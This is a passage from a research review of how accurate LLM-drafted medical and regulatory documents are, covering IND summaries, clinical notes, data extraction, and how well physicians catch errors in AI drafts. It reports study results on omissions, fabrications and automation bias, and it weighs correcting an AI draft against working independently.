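Eser and colleagues' study of IND summaries is one of the few public tests of a tool for drafting regulatory documents. They used the 2021 application and one that Takeda filed in January 2024, which had 58 study reports and 11,425 pages. Together, the two applications had about 30,000 pages. People had written the original summaries for both applications, which the FDA had cleared. Weave's tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, wrote new summaries of the pharmacology (what the drug does to the body), the pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and removes it) and the toxicology.

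An experienced regulatory writer scored these drafts on seven scales: correctness, completeness, consistency, redundancy, conciseness, clarity and emphasis. Each scale had several items, which the writer marked from 0 ("not present") to 3 ("fully compliant with regulatory expectations"). The researchers added up the marks and divided the total by the maximum possible. A draft marked 2 ("acceptable") on every item would score 67%.

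| Scale | 2021 application | 2024 application |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Correctness, all three subjects | above 89% | above 89% |
| Completeness, pharmacokinetics | 61% | 76% |
| Completeness, toxicology | 32% | 59% |
| Conciseness, pharmacokinetics | 30% | 66% |
| Emphasis, toxicology | 6.7% | 37% |

A score of 6.7% is one mark out of 15. The toxicology drafts for the 2021 application were therefore mostly true but gave readers almost no guide to what mattered. They described methods in detail, including recipes for buffer solutions, but used the phrase "at higher doses" where the reader needed the actual dose. The drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written documents, yet 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design. A reviewer who checked each sentence against its source would have passed most of them, and the FDA would still have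 received a summary that made the drug's harms hard to find.

The researchers report no critical regulatory errors, but this conflicts with their own definition. Before the test, they defined a critical error as a misrepresentation or omission likely to alter how regulators interpret the drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. They gave two examples, and both occurred in the drafts. The first was omitting the dose-formulation analysis, which is mandatory in safety studies that follow good laboratory practice and was missing from every draft. The second was giving an incorrect "no observed adverse effect level", as some drafts did for cells in a dish.

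It is more accurate to say that the drafts contained critical errors that the researchers did not count. One could defend the original claim by stressing the word "likely", because an FDA toxicologist would spot the misplaced no-effect levels at once and could find the dose-formulation analysis in the full study reports, which are part of the same application. The study's expert panel took a similar view, noting that no single error would necessarily keep regulators from accepting the documents. But the definition of a critical error covers the omission itself, with no exception for information that appears elsewhere. With such an exception, hardly any omission from a summary could be critical, because a summary's sources are always somewhere in the application. The researchers also wrote that the omissions made the drafts unsuitable for submission.

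They also conclude from the overall scores that 10–25% of the content needed revision, although they report elsewhere that 70–80% of cases needed cutting.

The study has other limits. One person did all the scoring. Weave sells the tool, Takeda is its customer, and the two companies paid for the work. Both applications were for large-molecule drugs in the same therapeutic area. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is now old. Most importantly, nobody scored the human-written summaries on the same scales, although Takeda had them. Human writers also leave things out and bury important results, especially in a first draft, so we can't tell from these scores whether the AI did worse than a person would have. The missing dose-formulation analysis is a failure either way, because the rules require it.

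### Visit notes

Researchers have compared AI-drafted clinical notes with human work more often. For a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues in the Veterans Health Administration recorded five primary-care visits in which actors played the patients. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The raters used a 50-point scale covering ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and freedom from hallucination.

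The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3, the medical newspaper Federal Practitioner reported. The AI notes were especially weak on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. They fell further behind in visits with background noise or medical masks, so speech recognition probably caused some of the problems, which a better LLM could not fully fix.

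The study does not show how good any particular model is, because the researchers' contracts with the vendors kept them from interpreting the results by vendor. It may also overstate the quality of clinicians' usual notes, because they wrote from a recording with no patients waiting. A small trial in an outpatient clinic, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, used a similar 40-point scale and got the opposite result. In 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments, the AI notes averaged 37.1 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. Eighteen pairs are too few to overturn the larger study, but they suggest that how AI notes compare with clinicians' notes depends on how much time the clinicians have to write.

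Researchers can also look at what clinicians change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The drafts came from two commercial AI scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. The researchers identified 713 edited passages and sorted them by content, placing some in several categories. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes to language style, including tone and expressions of certainty, made up only 7.2%.

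Many of the edits added or changed a detail that another clinician might act on. One changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day, and another changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit. Edits to how certain a statement sounded were rare (4.1%), but they show that some drafts contained unsupported interpretations. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and one replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, with a suspected drug reaction after blood tests for dermatomyositis came back negative.

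Counting edits is an imperfect way to measure errors. Guo and colleagues did not have the recordings, so they could not distinguish corrections from personal preferences or from additions of facts that the doctor knew but nobody had said aloud. Their sample included only notes with at least one edit, and edit data do not show errors that the clinician overlooked. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the average share of words each doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so a tool's edit rate may depend more on its users than on its drafts.

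### Data extraction for health economics

Extracted data should be easier to score than prose, because most items have one right answer. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, used AI to repeat an existing human review of the costs of pancreatic cancer that has spread. An LLM-based feature of the review platform Nested Knowledge extracted data from the articles, and a person compared each item with the table from the human review. The drug company Astellas sponsored the work.

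On average, 72.9% of the items from an article were correct, 13.4% were wrong, 5.3% were incomplete and 7.9% were missing. The AI did not get every item right for any article. Costs were the worst category, with 25.4% of items wrong, perhaps because articles report costs in inconsistent ways that require interpretation. For example, one article might give the cost per patient per month and another the total from diagnosis to death. If the AI puts a monthly cost in the column for totals, a reviewer who searches the article for the number will find it and may wrongly conclude the entry is correct.

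The AI did not fabricate any data, which the researchers attribute to the tool's drawing only on articles that users supply. But when they used it to screen full articles, it found only 17 of the 61 that the human review had included. The platform had no function for this task at the time, so the researchers improvised a method, and the result is a poor guide to AI screening in general. It still shows how large an omission can be, and a reviewer could verify every number from the 17 articles without learning that the other 44 existed.

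### Faults that recur and faults that may be fading

Omissions occur in every kind of document covered in this report and are usually more common than fabrications. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations in 147 AI summaries of patients' charts.

Two other studies counted both faults. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes the first, a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital doctors received summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* gives the error rates from the doctors' feedback on 100 of those summaries. The second study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, reports an audit of 50 draft notes. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote those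 drafts, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, a paper that tabulates such studies.

| Documents | AI | What the percentages count | Omissions | Fabrications or additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes (Taylor and colleagues) | Commercial scribe, 2024 | Notes with the fault | 18.0% | 11.5% |
| Emergency notes | Llama 3 8B | Faults per 100 drafts | 12% | 2% |
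| Intensive-care notes (Verma and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Items | 21.6% | 1.3% |
| Intensive-care notes (Verma and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Items | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Hospital summaries (Stanford) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Summaries with the fault | 25% | 2% |
| Health-economics data (Wang-Silvanto and colleagues) | Nested Knowledge | Items | 7.9% | 0% |

What counts as an omission is partly a matter of judgement, and people leave things out too. For the six omissions in the emergency notes, the researchers checked what six doctors had written by hand about the same cases. In 21 of 36 notes (58%), the doctor had left out the same item. The researchers infer that these items were unimportant, which is plausible, but the doctors could also have overlooked the same important items as the AI.

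AI summaries can contain more errors than doctors' summaries but need less rewriting, so how the two compare depends on the measure. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, found an average of 2.91 errors in AI summaries and 1.82 in doctors' summaries, with no significant difference in how harmful the average error could be. But in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors who revised summaries to meet a quality standard changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text by other doctors.

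Better models and better instructions both reduce omissions. Verma and colleagues gave the same instructions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on five cases. The newer model's share of omitted items was less than half the older model's. Its share of added items was higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. They had earlier revised the instructions three times, telling the model to be complete and adding a section for orders and medications, which cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's omissions from 31.6% to 18.0% on their one test case.

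Some of the worst faults in the Weave drafts might not recur today. A better prompt might have prevented the dose-formulation omission even with GPT-4 Turbo, and a newer model might not misplace no-effect levels. This is a guess, because nobody has published a repeat of the test with a newer model. Wrong emphasis may be harder to fix, because the model has to identify which findings would worry a regulator. Only Eser and colleagues scored emphasis separately, so there is no evidence on whether it has improved.

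Fabrications may be becoming rarer in documents that an LLM drafts from supplied sources. The Stanford doctors found them in 2% of summaries, compared with 11.5% of the visit notes from 2024, but the hospitals, documents and methods all differed. The same doctors still found inaccuracies in 20% of the Gemini 2.5 Pro summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, is the newest model whose drafts doctors checked in any of these studies, so error rates for the models that companies can buy in December 2026 are unknown.

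The two studies of Gemini 2.5 Pro also differ on omissions. Doctors in the Stanford pilot reported omissions in a quarter of the summaries they reviewed. Doctors in Lin and colleagues' study worked from a list of likely omissions and confirmed more than five per summary. The summaries came from different set-ups, and Lin and colleagues may have counted smaller omissions. But doctors who read a summary without such a list probably overlook much of what is missing.

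## Measuring what reviewers miss

Researchers can measure a reviewer's detection rate only if they know which errors the draft contains, and the surest way to know is to plant them. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four drafts contained a serious error. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. Only one physician corrected all four.

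### Four faulty replies

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. Two drafts contained wrong facts: one misspelled a medicine's name, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two omitted warnings of an emergency. One did not identify the signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with clear signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

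A physician who knows the medicine can spot the misspelling from the draft alone. To find the error in the stomach-virus reply, the physician has to go back to the message and work out what is wrong with the child, which is most of the work the draft seems to have done already.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, while between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least a fifth of the physicians must therefore have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that counts edits can't assume that a reviewer who changed a draft found the error.

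Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians caught wrong facts and omissions at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. This seems to contradict the common view that omissions are harder to catch, but the study was too small to settle the matter. Five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference between the two kinds of error.

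Other studies that Fox and colleagues cite found higher detection rates for omissions. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of them. Twelve radiologists looking for words missing from reports found 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. The radiologists had an easier task, because the rest of the report made the gaps noticeable.

LLMs that check clinical notes are much worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. Fox and colleagues tested eight checker designs on pairs of notes identical except for one error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the checkers scored the faulty note lower 79–94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so only 50–63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A clinic can't simply rely on this kind of software to find omissions its doctors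 miss.

Reviewers did much better at catching a fabrication in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, where a draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the passage, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A detection rate can't be estimated from a single error, but when a draft falsely reports a procedure, the reviewer at least has something to look up.

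After Biro and colleagues' exercise, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. These answers had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. Yet all except one of the physicians had sent a patient a reply with a serious mistake, so doctors' satisfaction with a tool is weak evidence of whether they are catching its errors.

Biro and colleagues suspect automation complacency, meaning that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were good. That is plausible, but the study could not test it because all 20 physicians worked from drafts. Nobody knows how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. A physician who had not kept up with vaccination advice would probably have got that answer wrong with or without AI.

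### Checking at work

Nobody plants errors in everyday practice, so most evidence from it comes from asking clinicians what they check or recording what they change. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 professionals at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used an LLM for documentation at least once a week, usually ChatGPT, and mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries. They said they verified an average of 70.3% of the LLM's outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six (64%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

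Users may still have read the remaining 30% of outputs before they went into the record. Stoiacovici and colleagues caution that experienced users may check the risky documents closely and skim the rest, which would be a sensible use of their time. The survey could not distinguish this from complacency. Users who trusted the tools more reported checking less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had encountered a serious error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. The error may have made them more careful, or they may have found it because they were already careful.

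The 70% figure is also self-reported and comes from one hospital, and people may overstate how carefully they check. Even if it is accurate, it measures effort, and a reviewer can read every line of a reply about stomach viruses and still not think of ketoacidosis.

British family doctors vary widely in how many of their AI-drafted notes they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey that included 141 users of AI scribes, 41% of those users said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3%. If the surveyed doctors' scribes failed at a similar rate, those who corrected a tenth or fewer must have signed some notes containing errors. Some may have done so knowingly, because about half of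 the 141 users considered the errors insignificant or minor.

Records of edits are more objective than surveys but no easier to interpret. Taylor and colleagues had edit data for 960 of the notes in their California pilot. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Since the typical draft in that pilot had a perfect score, many of the unedited notes may have needed no correction.

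Clinicians answering patients' messages can also avoid a draft's errors by ignoring the draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which clinicians used 17.5% of GPT-4's drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. That is far below the 35–45% in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but clinicians in the pilot left most drafts unused. If both of the pilot's percentages count all drafts, clinicians made few or no edits to about one in seven of the drafts they used.

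Clinicians seem to choose fairly well which AI drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports that an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians used and 0.69 in those they did not. This is some of the best evidence that review works in practice, although it depends on the checker being right. The used drafts had relatively more subtle errors in clinical reasoning, such as not telling a patient to seek urgent care or not explaining what to do if symptoms got worse. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed the same kind of error.

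Clinicians who do use a draft tend to stay close to it. In 2024, Shan Chen and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, asked six radiation oncologists to answer questions from imaginary cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing GPT-4's replies. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the answers the oncologists had written on their own. The oncologists did not know who had written the drafts and thought 31% of them were written by a human, so trust in machines can't fully explain the similarity. They often kept GPT-4's educational passages, perhaps because patients would find them useful.

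If the oncologists had sent GPT-4's drafts unedited, 7.1% could have put the patient at risk and 0.6% could have led to death, most often because the draft did not tell the patient to get help urgently. A reviewer who only improves the sentences already in the draft will not add that instruction.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments on diagnosis provide stronger evidence of automation bias because researchers can compare how clinicians perform with good and bad advice. But these clinicians judge images or cases rather than correct documents.

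Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They saw what they believed was an AI's rating of how suspicious each image looked. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
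|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had made up the AI's ratings, and the error rate of 12 in 40 was much higher than that of systems in clinical use. No patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that an AI's ratings can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic. Unlike someone checking a document against its sources, the radiologists could not look up the right rating.

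Sánchez also reviews an experiment that is more relevant to omissions. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have treated the missing mark as a sign that nothing was there. A reviewer may similarly assume that there were no liver findings when a toxicity summary doesn't mention the liver. This study was also small, and its test set contained unusually many AI errors.

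The harm from wrong advice has to be weighed against the benefit of correct advice, because people can follow bad advice too readily and still do better overall if the advice is usually good. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

Two randomized trials have tested physicians with faulty advice from LLMs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, held in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according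 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given faulty AI recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, but both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the faulty advice didn't affect performance on those three, it lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which evidently did not protect them fully. No group worked without AI, so it isn't clear whether the physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have without AI.

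In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. To counter automation bias, they also showed one group ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be trivial or large.

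Physicians did better when warned which recommendations to doubt, which suggests that part of the problem is where they direct their attention. This result may not carry over to natural errors. Other LLMs might readily detect a mistake that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they could make the same mistake as ChatGPT when the error is its own.

Doctors are harder to mislead in some experiments than in others. A study of skin diagnosis by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, had nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, and medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced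 doctors did. But the physicians also deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, as happens in draft-first review.

A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found little sign of automation bias. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which doctors' notes came from consultations where the chatbot had helped, and it did hardly better than chance. They conclude that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. This is reassuring about copying, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught any.

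### Why speech-recognition notes came out better

The most encouraging figures on human review come from speech recognition, an older technology. O'Kane and colleagues, in their review of AI scribes, cite a study in which human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This seems to contradict the simulation in which physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

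The primary study is *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). It followed 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional medical transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers identified errors by comparing every version of the note with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through billing or litigation.

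| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Most of the improvement came before any doctor saw the text. Transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41. Doctors then reduced them by about half, to 21. These are net figures, because a reviewer can also introduce errors. The doctors had the harder task, since the transcriptionists had already removed the obvious mistakes. Still, the fall from 14.7% to 7.8% best describes the effect of a doctor reviewing a fairly clean draft.

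The transcriptionists had several advantages over the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study. Correcting text was their job, and they could check each word against a recording. Missing words were the most common error, at 35% of the total, but the transcriptionists could hear them in the recording. The physicians had no recording or other source showing that the reply about the child should have sent the family to hospital.

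Many of the software's errors were also easy to spot. It turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated" and "serial" into "cereal". About one word in 14 was wrong, too many for anyone to grow complacent about its drafts. LLMs, by contrast, usually write fluent sentences that fit their context, and most of their drafts are good enough that reviewers may come to trust them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify.

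But the type of error can't be the whole explanation. Some of the software's mistakes read well, such as a "no" inserted before "distal biliary obstruction", or the heart drug verapamil in place of Rapamune, which prevents organ transplant rejection. And doctors sometimes overlooked obvious faults. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank marked with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

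A doctor who signs a note containing a row of question marks has probably not read it closely. Zhou and colleagues wonder whether doctors have enough time and resources for even a superficial review. They could not test this because they recorded how long each note waited for a signature (a median of about 23 hours), not how long the doctor spent reading it.

Studies of speech recognition without transcriptionists support the idea that a dedicated reviewer matters. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study in which emergency doctors corrected the software's text themselves. The documents they produced this way contained 4.3 times as many errors as those they typed, and took 18% longer. In another study, 23% of breast-imaging reports made with speech recognition had a major error, compared with 4% of those that people transcribed from dictation. Speech recognition is much better today,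 so the sizes of these gaps are out of date. But when an AI scribe sends its draft straight to the doctor, there is still no dedicated reviewer.

Reviewers with no other task also miss errors. Two of them independently searched 33 of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor, but some involved clinical information. In another case, a doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

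The evidence suggests that the result was better mainly because a dedicated reviewer had a complete source, and partly because the errors were often obvious. A drug company whose quality-control staff check every number in a clinical study report against the corresponding table has a similar arrangement, and might catch miscopied numbers about as well. It has less reason to expect the same success with a missing toxicity finding or an unjustified conclusion.

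### Planted errors and real ones

The number of errors that researchers plant can affect the result. In Biro and colleagues' study, four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment the share was 30% after the first ten mammograms, and in the two trials with ChatGPT half the recommendations were wrong. Scribes' notes had a verified failure 31.3% of the time, which suggests that 22% is not too high for errors of any kind. Dangerous errors are rarer. Of GPT-4's replies to cancer patients, 7.1% posed a risk, and 5.3% of the visit notes that Taylor and colleagues' doctors rated had an error in one of the two most severe grades.

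Reviewers could miss more errors at work than in the experiments, because complacency is more likely when a system seldom fails. They could also miss fewer, because they know their patients, can open the chart, and will have to answer for the result, whereas a wrong reply in a simulation harms nobody. No study has measured the same clinicians' detection rates in a simulation and in their own practice, so it isn't known which effect is larger.

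Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 drafts like GPT-4's replies to the cancer patients. About 71 would be risky, and if the clinic's doctors missed two thirds of those, about 47 would reach patients. The real number would be lower if the doctors discarded the worst drafts, as they seem to do in live use. It could be higher if most of the risky drafts had omissions that the doctors found especially hard to notice. This estimate combines two small studies of different doctors and messages, so a clinic would need to test its own staff for a reliable figure.

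### The missing comparison with human drafts

A reviewer who misses an error in an AI draft might have missed the same error in a colleague's. To find out, researchers would have to give reviewers equally faulty drafts written by AI and by people. Biro and colleagues did not do this, and such comparisons are rare.

An experiment that Sánchez cites came close. The researchers gave physicians the same incorrect diagnostic advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If the same is true of document review, reviewers' difficulties come largely from relying on somebody else's judgement, and companies had the problem long before they used LLMs. A senior toxicologist may be just as inclined to accept the conclusion of a junior colleague's summary as that of an LLM's.

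Machine drafts can also end up with fewer errors than human writing if the review is good enough. Zhou and colleagues found 0.3 errors per 100 words in the signed speech-recognition notes, while their earlier study had found 0.45 in notes that clinicians typed. The two studies used different notes, and the comparison doesn't account for how serious the errors were. Still, it is a reason not to assume that text written by a doctor is safer.

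## Choosing between correcting a draft and working independently

The number of errors that get through depends partly on how a company arranges the review. A specialist who lists a study's main findings before opening the AI draft can see when the draft omits one, but making the list takes time. The company could instead use that time for a second check of a corrected draft, or save it by having another model check the draft.

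| Arrangement | Work for specialists | Errors it can catch | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist corrects the AI draft | One check | Wrong facts and fabrications, if the specialist opens the sources | Omissions, and plausible conclusions that the specialist accepts |
| Another specialist checks the corrected draft | Two checks | Slips by the first specialist | Anything that misleads both of them |
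| A specialist and the AI work separately, and someone compares the results | One full piece of work and a comparison | Omissions and fabrications by either side | Errors that both make in the same way |
| Another model checks or repeats the first model's work | Settling disagreements | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that models share, including many omissions |

Systematic reviews are the best place to compare correcting a draft with working independently. Review teams had two people extract data from articles long before LLMs existed, and most of the items they extract have a right answer.

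### Two people and one article

To extract data, a reviewer fills in a standard form with facts from each article, such as how many patients took an antibiotic and how many of them had diarrhoea. Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a planned test of Claude. Reviewers who are short of time may instead have one person extract the data and another verify them against the article, which is draft-first review with a human draft.

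Verifying a draft takes less time than repeating the work independently. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, reviewers took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract the data from a trial, and a colleague took 8.0 minutes to verify them. A second, independent extraction would have taken about 16 minutes instead of eight, plus the time to settle disagreements.

Extracting data independently takes longer than verifying an existing extraction, but it lowered error rates only slightly in two randomised trials. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes both. In a trial by Buscemi and colleagues, the error rate was 14.5% with independent extraction and 17.7% with verification. In a trial by Li and colleagues, the rates were 15% and 16%. An early report on Li's trial, *Data Abstraction Assistant,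 a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy* (Saldanha, Smith and colleagues), gives the time per article as about 90 minutes with verification and 142 with independent extraction. The trial also tested software that linked each item to its place in the article, which did not reduce errors.

Independent extraction should have done much better if the two reviewers' errors were unrelated. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) cites a study in which reviewers got about a quarter of the items wrong, whatever their experience. Two such reviewers with unrelated errors would both be wrong on only about 6% of items (0.25 × 0.25), and comparing their answers would expose the other errors. The pairs in the two trials ended up with about 15% of items wrong. This comparison is rough because the articles and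 people were different, but it suggests that reviewers get the same items wrong or settle their disagreements wrongly.

Double extraction did better in Zhu and colleagues' own trial. They asked 99 graduate students in China to extract four numbers from each of 20 articles: the size of each treatment group and how many patients in it had a particular side effect. Working alone, the students got at least one number wrong in 65% of the articles about drugs and 60% of the others. Forty-three pairs then compared their answers and discussed the differences, which reduced the rates to 45% and 40%.

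If the students' errors were independent and a pair always chose the right answer when one of them had it, the expected rates would be about 42% and 36%. The pairs came close to these rates, though they had a chance to do better, because two students with different wrong answers could notice the difference and return to the article. They still left errors in more than a third of the articles. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a third extractor, but by the same arithmetic, that would still leave errors in about a quarter of the articles.

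Mathes and colleagues conclude that two independent extractors may not be necessary for all data. The errors in the studies they reviewed often changed the numerical results but seldom the conclusions. They suggest concentrating on the data that determine a review's conclusions, which is roughly what Cochrane requires.

### An AI draft with a human checker

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested draft-first review within six systematic reviews already under way. It compared a process in which Claude extracted the data and a person verified them with one in which people did all the work. The reviews yielded 9,341 data items from 63 studies, and the people judging the answers did not know which process had produced them.

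| Measure | Claude and a human checker | Humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity (share of the available data extracted correctly) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (share of the extracted data that was right) | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The checker verified what Claude had already extracted, so the study tests draft-first review but not independent review. The researchers call the study a "parallel-group" comparison, which means that different groups received different treatments over the same period, not that Claude and the checker worked in parallel.

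The difference in accuracy amounts to about 187 fewer errors among the 9,341 items. The narrow confidence intervals (90.4% to 91.6% for Claude with a checker, 88.3% to 89.6% for humans alone) make this difference look more certain than it is. Their width matches a calculation that treats every item as independent, but the items came from only 63 studies, and one confusing article can cause several errors. For major errors, the intervals overlap. The study is therefore good evidence that a human checker with Claude can match people working alone, but weaker evidence that the pair does better.

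The AI-assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. They used three versions of Claude, the newest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model might produce a better first extraction.

Missed items were the most common error in both processes. After the human check, 99.2% of the data in the AI-assisted tables were correct, but about a tenth of the data that should have been included were missing. An audit of only the completed entries would not have found these omissions.

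In the preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the researchers measured accuracy against "enhanced human data extraction". If the people who prepared that standard made a mistake, a correct answer from Claude could count as an error. The preprint concludes that an LLM can improve accuracy. The evidence better supports the published paper's weaker claim that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative.

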